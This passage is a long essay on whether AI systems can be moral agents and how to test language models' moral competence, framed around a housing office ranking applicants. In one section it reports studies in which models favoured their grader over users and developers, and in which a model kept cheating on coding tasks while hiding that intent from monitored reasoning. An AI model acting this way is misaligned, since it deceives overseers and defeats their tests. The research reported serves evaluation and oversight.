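Véliz requires only that a moral agent have "a sense of what pleasure and pain are". It need not have felt every kind of pain, because it can work out the rest from that sense, as people who have never given birth can sympathise with those who have. Semler doubts that people's own experience contributes so much to their moral understanding. Having been sad doesn't enable someone to understand depression, and a depressed friend might resent the suggestion that it does. People can also see why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, even though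 they cannot imagine what its suffering is like.

This doesn't quite answer Véliz, because the people who worry about octopuses have all felt pain themselves and may be drawing on that. Semler admits that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, and that it is partly speculative to claim one could. His firmest conclusion is that people who think experience is necessary must explain what it adds. Even if they can't, this shows only that a machine could have the four capacities without feeling. A zombie organised internally like a human being might have all four, but a language model is organised differently, so we still have to check whether it has each one.

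### Agents that can do wrong and agents that can be blamed

In the thesis, Semler uses the same four capacities to distinguish agents that can do wrong from agents that can also be blamed. To do wrong, an agent must be able to act intentionally and have moral concepts. Semler calls such an agent a deontic moral agent. To deserve blame, it must also be responsive to moral reasons and have moral understanding.

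A lion that kills a gazelle acts, but it does nothing wrong because it has no moral concepts. A toddler who shares toys only to get someone to play with isn't yet acting morally either. Lennie, the man with a cognitive impairment in Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, partly understands that he has done wrong when he kills an animal, but not well enough to be responsible for it. Semler includes Huckleberry Finn among these cases. Huck protects Jim, who has escaped from slavery, while believing that he ought to turn him in. Semler agrees with Nomy Arpaly that Huck is responding to what makes his act right, but denies that Huck understands enough to deserve praise. Readers who admire Huck may conclude that Semler requires too much understanding.

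The distinction affects whether people can say that a machine did wrong, and whom they can blame. If a bank put a giraffe in charge of security and it walked off with the money, the giraffe would have done nothing wrong, but the manager who appointed it would have. If an AI system had intentions and moral concepts but little moral understanding, its unfair ranking of families could be a wrong for which nobody was to blame. The director might still be to blame for the separate wrong of giving the system the job.

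### Denials that present systems have these capacities

Semler describes the thesis's approach as functionalist and accepts that an artificial moral agent is possible in principle. But Semler argues that existing systems are not even agents in the ordinary sense, because they have no mental states. According to Daniel Dennett's theory of mental states, a thing has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it is a good way to explain and predict its behaviour. Semler thinks that for chatbots it usually isn't. A person playing twenty questions chooses an object and answers accordingly, but a chatbot gives answers that fit a range of objects, and it may name a different one each time the user asks for its last reply again. Saying that it was thinking of a pineapple therefore wouldn't explain its answers. On another theory, beliefs are inner representations of things in the world, and Semler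 finds too little evidence that language models have these.

Semler also denies that chatbots respond to moral reasons as moral reasons. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers. Semler compares such a chatbot to a man who doesn't tell a sexist joke because the women in the room would stop talking to him. The man has a reason to keep quiet, but not a moral one. Similarly, the chatbot would have learned to give sexist answers if raters had preferred them. Children also learn partly through praise and scolding, and a child whose parents rewarded cruelty might well become cruel. Semler replies that children come to reflect critically on the principles they were taught, while systems trained this way seem unable to.

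These denials depend on what the systems can do, and the thesis's evidence ends with GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) describes newer agents that reason well across many fields, recall information over long interactions, and adjust their plans in response to feedback. When such an agent spends hours looking for a fault in a program and abandons one approach for another, the best way to predict its next step is often to ask what it is trying to do. This makes it harder to deny, on Dennett's theory, that these systems have any mental states. The newer agents weaken the argument about ratings less, because a system could plan very well and still aim only to please.

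Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that AI systems have even the agency of a bacterium. A bacterium constantly adjusts to its surroundings in order to survive, whereas an AI system pursues objectives set by its designers and doesn't learn from what happens to it after training. But evolution gave the bacterium its goal, and it can't choose another, so having an objective set from outside can't by itself rule out basic agency. The contrast in learning is more convincing. Semler gives the example of AlphaZero, a chess program that would keep breaking a newly introduced rule however many games it lost, because its training is over. An AI agent that keeps notes can do better, though its underlying model usually stays the same.

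Formosa and colleagues make a stronger case that AI systems lack full autonomy than that they lack basic agency. Full autonomy requires an agent to set its own goals, choose among worthwhile options and critically examine its values. They compare AI systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing, except that the systems also lack the ability to question what they were taught. This is close to Semler's point about children, and it too rests on a premise that may not hold for new systems. Formosa and colleagues allow that a future system without consciousness might have a limited form of moral agency, perhaps by combining learned behaviour with explicit moral principles. They think such a system might be a moral agent without being a moral patient, because without experiences its interests could not matter to it.

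Better performance would do less to answer the objection in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026), which argues that only an agent that can make commitments can be morally responsible. Such an agent must regard its actions as its own, and its thoughts must mean something to it. A woman who thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken if there isn't one, whereas a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is only faulty, because its reading means something only to the people who use it. Keshet thinks a language model's outputs are like the thermometer's reading. A model calculates how probable each possible next word is and then draws one, often partly at random. This is why it can answer the same question differently on different occasions, but Keshet does not count such random variation as choice.

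Keshet is right that randomness isn't choice, but it doesn't follow that a system that draws words from probabilities never weighs reasons. Semler cites Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner's warning against this kind of inference: a piano consists of hammers that hit strings, yet it can produce harmony. We can describe the small steps accurately without knowing what they add up to. Keshet also replies to functionalists that producing the same outputs as a thinker doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists care about inner organisation as well as outputs, so this reply doesn't address much of their position. Keshet's argument rests on the premise that the right organisation isn't enough to make a system's states meaningful to it, which is the point Searle and his critics disagreed about.

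One of Keshet's examples is easier to test. A model may generate a statement that people ought to keep their promises and later generate a justification for breaking them, without the capacity to reconcile the two. The housing office could show a model both answers and check whether its reply revises one, explains the difference, or justifies the later one. Success wouldn't prove that the model was committed to anything, but the test would show the office whether it could rely on the model to apply a policy consistently.

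### The case for competence without feeling

People who think that present systems have some of these capacities usually argue from what the systems do. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, whom Semler discusses, describe asking ChatGPT to make up a name for a historical figure and then state facts about that person. It chose "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre and gave facts that fitted him. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the simplest explanation is that the model intends the name to refer to Robespierre. Semler replies that the earlier conversation makes facts about Robespierre the most probable continuation. That may be true, but both explanations could be correct. A stronger point in Semler's favour is that one impressive answer doesn't justify attributing intentions to a system whose behaviour is otherwise unstable.

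Howells-Whitaker and Lazar defend the importance of moral competence differently, starting from the political philosopher John Rawls's definition of a person as someone with two moral powers. One is a sense of justice, roughly the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what is worth having in life. Rawls wanted a definition that citizens could share despite their disagreements about the mind or the soul. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, so an AI system without it could in principle be a person. They assume that the special standing of persons rests on the ability to reason and act morally rather than on feelings, which animals such as shrimp also have.

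However, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think that present systems are persons. They doubt that a language model alone will ever have the two powers, and they think the memory and tools that developers now add are insufficient. One problem is that Rawls attributes the powers to people over a complete life, while a model that runs for a few minutes has little opportunity to revise its view of the good. They expect the powers to appear only if developers deliberately build them in. So their argument gives a functionalist grounds for saying that feeling is unnecessary, but anyone who says that today's systems have moral capacities needs evidence about those systems.

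### Where a sceptic and a functionalist would place each capacity

The table shows how these arguments apply to current language-model agents. The sceptic agrees with Keshet that the system's states must mean something to the system, and with Véliz that moral understanding requires some experience of pleasure and pain. The functionalist thinks inner organisation is enough for every capacity except shared feeling, and judges these agents on that basis.

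They agree more often than one might expect. The sceptic can accept that a model picks out many of the letters that matter, just as a smoke alarm detects smoke even though smoke means nothing to it. The soundness of an argument for a decision also doesn't depend on who produces it. A model discloses what led to its decision only if its account matches the process, and Semler cites evidence that such accounts can leave out something that influenced the answer.

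Where they disagree, the sceptic calls a capacity simulated and the functionalist calls it approximated. Neither calls any of the capacities real, so both have reason to expect failures. The functionalist would look for them mainly in hard or unfamiliar cases, while the sceptic would look in ordinary ones too.

| Capacity | Sceptic | Functionalist | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on beliefs, desires and intentions | Simulated: nothing matters to the system | Approximated: its aims are fairly steady within a task | No |
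| Noticing morally relevant facts | Approximated: it picks up many and misses some | Approximated, for the same reason | Yes |
| Applying moral concepts | Simulated: it follows patterns in text and ratings | Approximated: it uses them well in familiar cases | No |
| Weighing considerations | Simulated: it does not treat them as reasons | Approximated: changing the facts often changes the answer appropriately | No |
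| Justifying a decision | Approximated: many of its arguments are sound | Approximated, for the same reason | Yes |
| Disclosing what led to a decision | Approximated: its account may omit a real influence | Approximated, for the same reason | Yes |
| Changing course when corrected | Approximated: mostly within one task or conversation | Approximated, for the same reason | Yes |
| Moral understanding | Simulated: it has never felt pleasure or pain | Approximated: it shows Hills's abilities in some cases | No |
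| Understanding feelings | Simulated: it has no experience to draw on | Approximated: it often infers them correctly | No |
| Sharing feelings | Simulated: it feels nothing | Simulated, for the same reason | Yes, if both think it is not conscious |
| Being answerable | Simulated: it can apologise but cannot commit itself | Simulated: it does not persist as one agent that others could hold to account | Yes, for different reasons |

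## Testing whether a system can be relied on morally

The sceptic and the functionalist both expect the housing office's language model to fail somewhere, so the office has to test it. Suppose it tests the model on 300 old letters that experienced caseworkers have already judged, and the model makes no serious mistakes. The director can be about 95% confident that the model would go seriously wrong on no more than one letter in a hundred, as long as future letters resemble the old ones. At that rate, there could still be nine serious mistakes in nine hundred applications.

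Future letters may not resemble the old ones. If applicants start using chatbots to write them, every letter may become fluent and calm, and a model that had learned to identify fear by short, broken sentences would miss the frightened applicants. So even someone who is sure the model isn't a moral agent has a reason to care how it arrives at its good answers.

The office could instead test more letters and ignore the causes, which would be sensible for a common task that never changes. But if one letter in 2,000 contains a hint that a child is in danger, the office would need about 40,000 letters to find twenty examples.

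### Performance and competence

Moral performance is how often a system's outputs are morally acceptable. Moral competence is the ability to produce acceptable outputs on the basis of the considerations that make them acceptable. Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities draw this distinction in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Nature, February 2026). They argue that evidence of competence is probably the best evidence that a system will keep performing well in widespread use. Competence, like understanding in Hills's account, requires more than the right verdict, but researchers can test for it without settling whether a system feels anything.

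The philosopher Joshua May, one of the group, explained the work to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham. May doesn't believe current systems are morally competent, though future ones might be. The group identifies three difficulties in finding out whether a system is morally competent.

The first difficulty, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, is that a model may be reproducing something from its training data. Language models are trained on most of the dilemmas that philosophers and psychologists have published, along with the commentary. A good answer about a man who steals a drug to save his dying wife, a case that psychologists have used for decades, therefore shows very little. Haas and colleagues want adversarial tests, which use unfamiliar questions designed to defeat guesswork. One of their examples involves artificial insemination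 and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A model that relies on resemblance to familiar cases might repeat what people usually write about incest, even though this case is different.

The second difficulty is moral multidimensionality. Many considerations affect what is right, they interact, and they come mixed with facts that don't matter. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong, but usually fine if you are planning a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. This suggests a confirmatory test, which looks for positive evidence that the right facts are producing the answer. The tester adds the surprise party and checks that the model becomes more lenient, then changes the day and checks that the answer stays the same. Testers should also vary the format, because researchers have found that models can give opposite answers to the same question when it is multiple-choice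 and when it is open-ended.

The third difficulty is pluralism. According to UAB Reporter, morality varies between cultures and fields of work, so a good test in one country may be a bad one in another. The survey *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) instead describes pluralism as a problem with the models, which can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks and may have no stable one. The two problems are connected because a model with users in many countries may need to work within several outlooks. A tester who gets two different answers then has to find out whether the model adapted to the user or was inconsistent. Testing is easier for the housing office because it has one allocation policy, under which two families in the same circumstances should get the same place on the list.

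### Picking out the facts that matter

Moral sensitivity is the ability to notice morally relevant facts. For years, researchers hardly tested it directly. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of language models from 2020 to 2025. Fifty-two compared the model's judgements with a reference answer, and only three tested whether the model could tell that it needed more information. They found only one that gave models a raw stream of information in which to find the relevant facts. The others used stories whose writers had already left out most of the irrelevant details and often described the relevant facts with words like "steal" or "betray".

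Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tried to measure how much this helps. They divided moral competence into five tasks:

1. identify the morally relevant features of a situation;
2. judge how important each one is;
3. explain why each one matters;
4. combine these reasons into an overall judgement;
5. spot what further information would help.

Members of the public and six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did all five tasks for twelve stories from earlier research. Then 590 other people compared pairs of answers and chose the better one for each task. No model did significantly worse than the public on any task, and four did better at identifying relevant features. On that task, the results imply that people would prefer GPT-4o's answer to the human one about 58% of the time.

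For a second experiment, the researchers wrote twelve new stories without morally loaded words and with irrelevant details mixed in. Three of the six models now did worse than the public at identifying relevant features. People would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer only about 41% of the time. The models still did at least as well as the public at explaining why features mattered and at reaching a conclusion. Professional philosophers, who took part only in this experiment, did no better than the public on any task.

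The change is real but not huge, and the human answers had an advantage because the researchers picked the best of several for each story. In the second experiment, the stories were new and the relevant facts were harder to find, so the models may have done worse because they could no longer rely on memory, because they couldn't separate the facts from the clutter, or both.

A more recent test by some of the same researchers gave a more encouraging result. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) produced MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 short stories covering concerns from harm and fairness to loyalty and sanctity. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of each story, then asked again after adding an emotional anecdote, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history. If a model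 can identify what is morally relevant, its two lists should be much the same.

The researchers compared lists using software that turns text into numbers and scores how close two texts are in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Lists for unrelated stories scored about 0.61 on average. Lists for the same story with and without distractions averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed but apparently not the general content. Lists from a much smaller and weaker model sometimes scored no better than lists for unrelated stories, so the measure can detect some failures.

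It may still miss the failures that worry the housing office most. Suppose a model lists ten features, one of which is that a child is alone at night. After a distraction, the other nine reappear with a similarity of 0.86, but the one about the child is missing and its closest match scores only 0.61. The average falls to about 0.84, which would still look like a success. Kilov and colleagues also point out that a model that gave the same generic list for every story would look perfectly stable. MORPH-1K also has no human comparison, because the method is meant to work without one.

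### Marking the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) tests how models reason about dilemmas that have more than one defensible answer. In one, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal out of kindness, and the user wonders whether to force it down. In another, an AI research agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote over 23,000 marking criteria for 1,000 such cases. Each criterion has a weight, from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically harmful. The language model GPT-oss-120b then checked the written reasoning of fourteen models, including its own, against the criteria for 500 of the cases.

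On average, the reasoning met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 53% of those about identifying relevant considerations and 48% of those about weighing them logically. In a case about an AI chess tutor, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to see that relying on the tutor could weaken students' independent thinking and so their play in the next tournament. Scores barely correlated with results on popular maths and coding tests, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a model good at programming also reasons well about ethics.

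These scores look poor, but it isn't clear what a good score would be. To check the criteria, experts wrote high-quality analyses of about 500 words each for 30 cases. These analyses averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the test underrates the models. The experts had listed everything a good analysis might cover, while the models had written analyses, which normally leave some things out. When Zhu and Lazar asked models to write marking criteria too, the lists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the experts' considerations. The same models' ordinary analyses had scored 68% to 72%.

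The wording of the criteria also lowered the scores. *MoReBench*'s instructions required each criterion to describe something that most good answers would include, but Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the criteria were too specific. Some required an answer to make two points at once, or to make a point in a particular way. After they had these criteria rewritten, the average score of thirteen models rose from 71% to 89% for the same answers.

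This shows that the low scores were partly a result of the marking, but it is weaker evidence that the models reason well. GPT-5.4 proposed the new wording and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed it, and both were among the models that benefited. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89%, a point behind Claude Opus 4.6. Either the small model reasons almost as well as the large one or the test has become too easy to tell them apart. Long lists also have an advantage when padding loses no marks.

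Zhu and Lazar do show that models can identify most of the considerations that experts would raise. Their conclusion is limited to tidy written dilemmas, and they accept that a model could do well on these and still fail in messier settings. *Position* (2026), a critique of current moral tests, makes the related complaint that researchers have learned a lot about models' values but much less about whether models can work out what those values require in practice. For example, a ranking model might treat violence as important but be unable to work out how to treat a court order that expired last month.

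### Making consistent choices

Someone who weighs moral considerations should usually be able to rank wrongs by how bad they are. If breaking a promise is worse than being rude, and being rude is worse than being late, then breaking a promise should be worse than being late. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models for this property, called transitivity.

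They used short descriptions of seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. Each model saw every pair and had to choose the worse one. The researchers did this at six levels of severity and with the options in both orders, which gave twelve sets of choices per model and sixty in all. Instead of asking repeatedly, they read off the probability that the model gave to each answer. Each set then faced three standards:

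- **A weak ranking.** There is a single order of the seven wrongs that the model follows at least half the time for every pair. Thirty-six of the sixty sets met this standard.
- **A firm ranking.** The model follows a single order at least 90% of the time for every pair. Eight sets met it.
- **A mixture of rankings.** The model may use a different order each time, as a person torn between two outlooks might, as long as each order is consistent. Thirteen sets met it.

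A model can have a weak ranking and still fail the last standard. Suppose it always judges A worse than B and B worse than C, but judges A worse than C only half the time. Its weak ranking puts A first and C last. But no mixture of consistent orders could produce these choices, because any order that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. In general, if P(x, y) is the probability of judging x worse than y, a mixture requires P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) to be at most 1, and here it is 1.5.

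Swapping the order of the options changed the model's ranking, or the way in which it failed to have one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm first before the swap and second from last after it. Yet when the researchers averaged each model's choices over all twelve sets, four of the five models seemed to have a sensible ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. None of these average rankings matched any ranking that the same model had shown in an individual set. An office that looked only at average results could therefore believe that its model had priorities that it never followed.

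The results come with some reservations. Wasson and colleagues had to turn off the models' step-by-step reasoning to read the probabilities, so they don't know whether reasoning first would help. A model that rates several wrongs as about equally bad might fail the weak standard by only a tiny margin. People are also sensitive to the order of options, though earlier research found that human moral judgements are generally transitive.

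Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested choices in more realistic settings by having nine models act as agents in three scenarios. In one, a chemical leak is getting worse, and the agent can intervene at once or wait for legal review. In another, the agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who turned one down earlier because of the cost. In the third, a customer asks a financial company how it uses personal data, and the agent can answer or just link to the privacy policy.

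The researchers wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of stakes. They didn't say which choice was right. Instead they measured four properties that they think any coherent policy must have:

| Property | What it requires | How the score works |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Rewording the scenario makes no difference | 1 if every wording gives the same rate of acting; 0 if the wordings split as evenly as possible between always and never |
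| Monotonicity | As the stakes rise, the choice shifts in one direction only | Net change divided by total movement, corrected for chance: going from 20% to 60% and back to 40% gives about a third |
| Decisiveness | Repeated runs give the same choice | 1 − 4p(1 − p), averaged over the levels, where p is the rate of acting: 0 for a coin flip, 0.64 if nine runs in ten agree |
| Pareto viability | The agent takes an option that everyone affected prefers and everyone in charge permits | 2c − 1, where c is the share of correct choices |

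The overall score is the geometric mean of the four, so a zero on any one of them makes the total zero.

No model did well on all four properties in all three scenarios. At the level of stakes where rewording had the most effect, it changed how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an action by 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, this worst-case difference was over 50 points in at least one scenario. Success in one scenario was also a poor guide to success in the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on the data question.

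Some of the behaviour was sensible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time when it cost very little, but only 2% of the time when it would take half the customer's pension. On the data question it consistently chose openness, but it kept disclosing details even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. A firm commitment can therefore cause a failure when the facts change.

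Libert and colleagues conclude that language-model agents may not yet be the kind of thing that can follow a set of values. Three scripted scenarios without a human comparison are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Their four properties are also only a minimum, since a model can score almost perfectly while making the same choice however many people the leak endangers. But an agent that changes its decision when someone rewords the request is unsuitable for most roles, whatever one thinks about its values.

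### Why the studies disagree

In its overview *Language Model Moral Competence*, MINT Lab, a research group that produced several of these studies, observes that tests lead to different conclusions because they use different definitions of moral competence.

The dispute over *MoReBench* is mainly about scoring and task format. Zhu and Lazar re-marked the same answers from the same models, so better models can't explain the rise from 71% to 89%. Coverage is higher when models write the criteria themselves because the task is different.

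The 2025 experiments found weak moral sensitivity, while MORPH-1K found it mostly intact. The models in MORPH-1K were newer and had probably improved, but the tests also differed. In the earlier study, people judged whether a model's list was better than a human's, while MORPH-1K measured whether the list stayed the same, which even a mediocre list can do. Until somebody runs both generations of models through both tests, we can't say how much of the difference comes from the models.

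The most useful comparison is between MORPH-1K, where models seem stable, and the agent scenarios, where they don't. Three models, GPT-5.4, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, took part in both, so a difference in models can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.4 also took part in Zhu and Lazar's study:

| What GPT-5.4 had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Write marking criteria for a dilemma | Covered 88% of the experts' considerations |
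| Analyse a dilemma in its own words | Scored 68% under the experts' original criteria |
| List relevant features despite distractions | Kept to similar content, but the number of features changed |
| Choose an action in differently worded versions of a scenario | Rate of acting differed by up to 97 points |

The settings differed as well as the tasks, so this isn't a controlled experiment. Still, it suggests that the model's knowledge of what matters is much more reliable than its choices. The housing office therefore can't find out whether the model ranks applications consistently by testing how it discusses them.

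These findings also help update Semler's case against present systems, which was based on models from 2023 and 2024. Semler noted that chatbots could answer differently when asked the same thing again, and models in the agent scenarios still do this, at least for some choices. Models now rely less on irrelevant cues when they list what matters in a written story, but wording and order can still change their decisions. Developers have released newer models since these tests, so the office should treat the figures as reasons to check particular things, not as predictions about the model it is buying.

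### Reasons given and reasons acted on

A model might make good choices and give good reasons for them, even though those reasons are not what led to the choices. Semler suspects that chatbots trained on people's ratings aim only to please. If so, their good behaviour may stop when nobody is rating them.

In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to test whether artificial agents behave well for moral reasons. If an agent does, it should continue even as good behaviour requires greater sacrifice. The tester therefore increases the sacrifice step by step and sees when the agent stops behaving well.

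A more recent experiment examined how training affects a model's aims. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted something else. Versions from later in the run sided more with the grader.

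The run shows that reinforcement learning can push a model towards pleasing whoever grades it. It didn't include safety training, so it doesn't show that the models people use behave this way. If they do, that would be a serious problem for the housing office's tests, because a model that recognises a test may treat the tester as the grader. It would then behave well on the 300 old letters and perhaps differently in everyday use.

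Reading the model's reasoning may not solve this. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat, and penalised it for revealing an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. The model went on cheating but hid its intentions, so they appeared much less often in its reasoning. Anyone who relied on the reasoning to count the cheating would have greatly overestimated how well the training had worked. The researchers recommend against putting strong pressure on what models write in their reasoning.

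Written reasoning can still reveal a lot when nobody has trained the model to make it look good, and a buyer can ask the supplier whether anyone has. Testing the stated reasons against the model's behaviour is safer. If the ranking model's stated reason for putting a family first is a sick child, the office can remove the illness from the file and see whether the family moves down. The office can also change the nationality in a file where the reasoning never mentions it and see whether the ranking changes.

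### A procedure for one role

The office can combine these methods to test the ranking model in a few weeks. A bank or a hospital could adapt the test by changing the cases.

1. **Set the standard first.** List the decisions in the role and the mistakes that would be serious, and agree how many of each the office would accept. Have caseworkers do the same files independently, since a score means little without a human comparison on the same task.
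2. **Use complete, unfamiliar files.** Include the spelling mistakes, missing pages and irrelevant documents. Keep the files away from the supplier, and write some new ones about rare emergencies, because old records will contain too few.
3. **Change what shouldn't matter.** Take fifty files and vary the wording, the tone, the order of the applications and the applicants' names. Count how often a family's place changes.
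4. **Change what should matter.** Add a threat of violence, remove an illness, or make the overcrowding worse step by step. The family should move in the right direction and not back again. Compare the changes with the reasons that the model gives.
5. **Test the system that will actually run.** Use the same instructions, settings and software as in daily work, and repeat each case. Settings alone can matter a great deal: Libert and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.1 engaged in simulated insider trading 5% of the time when they removed most of the randomness from its outputs, and 53% of the time at a common setting.
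6. **Look at each kind of case separately.** An average can hide a group of families whom the model treats badly, or suggest priorities that it doesn't have. Report the worst results as well as the typical ones.
7. **Continue after launch.** Slip test files into the ordinary workload without any sign that they are tests, and have caseworkers re-rank a random sample of real ones. Repeat the whole procedure when the supplier changes the model.

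The results may support a smaller role than the office planned. Suppose the model finds nearly every hint of violence, including some that caseworkers missed, but moves a third of families up or down the ranking when someone rewords their letters. The office could then let it highlight passages for the caseworker and leave the ranking to a person or the old points formula.

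## Deciding whether reliable moral behaviour is enough

Suppose the housing office finds a system that passes every test. Its rankings match those of the best caseworkers, and rewording a letter no longer changes a family's place. The caseworker still doesn't want it to decide, but needs a reason other than accuracy, because the system makes no more mistakes than a person does.

### An executive who hands over a dismissal

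Semler looks for such a reason in the thesis chapter "Artificial Moral Behavior". In one example, Camilla, a corporate executive, has to dismiss one of two employees with different strengths and weaknesses because of budget cuts. There is a right answer, but finding it would take some hard judgements about how to weigh the evidence and more time than Camilla has. Company policy allows executives to delegate these decisions, so she does nothing wrong merely by not making this one herself. She could flip a coin, ask her assistant manager, or ask the company's AI system.

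The coin is a bad choice because it is unreliable and can't give reasons. Semler allows that flipping one might be acceptable if the two employees were equally deserving, but they aren't. The assistant manager has a good record in such cases, can explain his decisions, and is a moral agent. Semler then assumes that the AI system is as reliable as the assistant manager and can justify its choice as well as he can. Either would pick the person Camilla would have picked herself if she had the time. The only relevant difference left is that only the assistant manager is a moral agent.

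Why should it matter whether Camilla asks a person or an AI system? Either way, the same employee, Fabiana, loses her job and gets the same explanation in her letter. She can check the explanation against her own record, and its quality doesn't depend on who wrote it. Knowing that a person with beliefs and intentions chose her wouldn't help her pay her rent.

The case for indifference is even stronger if the system improves. Suppose an employer makes 1,000 of these choices a year, and its managers pick the wrong person 5% of the time while the system does so 2% of the time. If the employer insists on using managers, it wrongly dismisses 50 people a year instead of 20. Anyone who favours the managers should be able to justify the extra 30 dismissals to the people who lost their jobs.

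### Following duties without being a moral agent

This argument may seem suited to people who judge decisions only by their results. Someone who thinks morality consists of duties might doubt that a machine can follow them. Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue that duty-based standards apply only to moral agents, so nobody should hold AI systems to them.

Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian deontology for AI*, agrees that AI systems aren't moral agents but thinks they can still follow Kant's principles. Kant held that people should act only on a maxim that they could also will as a universal law. A maxim is the principle behind an action, such as "I will break my promises whenever keeping them is inconvenient". If everyone acted on that maxim, nobody would trust promises, so making them would be pointless. Kant also stated his principle in other ways, some of which refer to a rational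 will that AI systems don't have. Sanwoolu therefore uses only the universal-law version, following scholars who think all the versions lead to the same results.

Under this proposal, developers would make a system "morally constrained" without holding it morally accountable. Sanwoolu compares such a system to a child who tells the truth because her parents forbid lying, but who doesn't grasp the principle behind the rule.

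A well-known difficulty with Kant's test is that it applies to a maxim somebody has already formulated, and doesn't settle which facts the maxim should mention. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, causing someone pain is wrong, but it may not be if the pain is a lawful punishment, and it is wrong again if the court convicted an innocent person. People use judgement to see which of these facts matter. If someone threatened you into promising Toby $5,000, you would notice that the threat matters and revise your maxim about keeping promises.

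Sanwoolu argues that transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, have something that does the same job. They interpret each word in light of the other words, which lets them distinguish "lies" in "Speak no lies" from "lies" in "He lies down". This falls far short of noticing that a threat undermines a promise. Better evidence comes from the studies in which models listed most of the morally relevant features of written dilemmas.

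Sanwoolu also tried the idea on Gemini, Google's language model, asking it for the maxim of a man called Harry who bakes bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini's first answer was a maxim about wasting energy, which it classed as failing the test. When asked for alternatives, it gave one on which Harry might be using the oven just this once while working towards something more sustainable, and classed this maxim as one that would probably pass. Sanwoolu points out that Gemini's reasoning relied mostly on bad consequences, whereas a Kantian would look for a contradiction in what Harry wills.

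The larger problem for an employer who delegates dismissals is that Harry did the same thing under both maxims. A system that can choose its maxim can probably find an acceptable one for dismissing almost anybody. The employer would have to specify which facts every maxim must include, and then test whether the system used them.

Even so, Sanwoolu gives people who believe in duties a reason to consider indifference, because a system could respect limits on what an employer may do to people as well as aim at good results. Sanwoolu adds in an interview (Niccum, 2025, *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds*) that a system with an ethical framework could tell people why to do something as well as what to do. But Kant also thought that doing what duty requires has moral worth only when it is done because duty requires it, and Sanwoolu accepts that AI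 systems cannot act for that reason. This leaves open whether Fabiana is entitled to more than behaviour that conforms to duty.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, think that in some decisions people are entitled to more. They discuss autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without a person's approval. One of their objections is that nobody can turn moral judgement into a set of rules for a machine to follow. This is mainly a worry about mistakes, which Semler's case leaves out, and it has less force against language models, which learn largely from examples. Their other objection would apply even to a weapon that never attacked the wrong target:

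1. People should make certain decisions, such as whom to kill in war, for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires a suitable state of mind, such as a belief that some fact counts in favour of the action.
3. Machines have no such states.
4. So there is always a moral reason against letting a machine make these decisions, although other reasons can outweigh it.

Purves and colleagues support the first step with two imaginary soldiers. A racist joins an army fighting a just war. He obeys all the rules and kills only legitimate targets, but he does it because he hates their ethnic group. A sociopath joins the same army and also obeys all the rules, but the harm he does means nothing to him. A machine is more like the sociopath, since it lacks good reasons but has no bad ones. They expect people to be uneasy about a country that chose to fight its wars with sociopaths.

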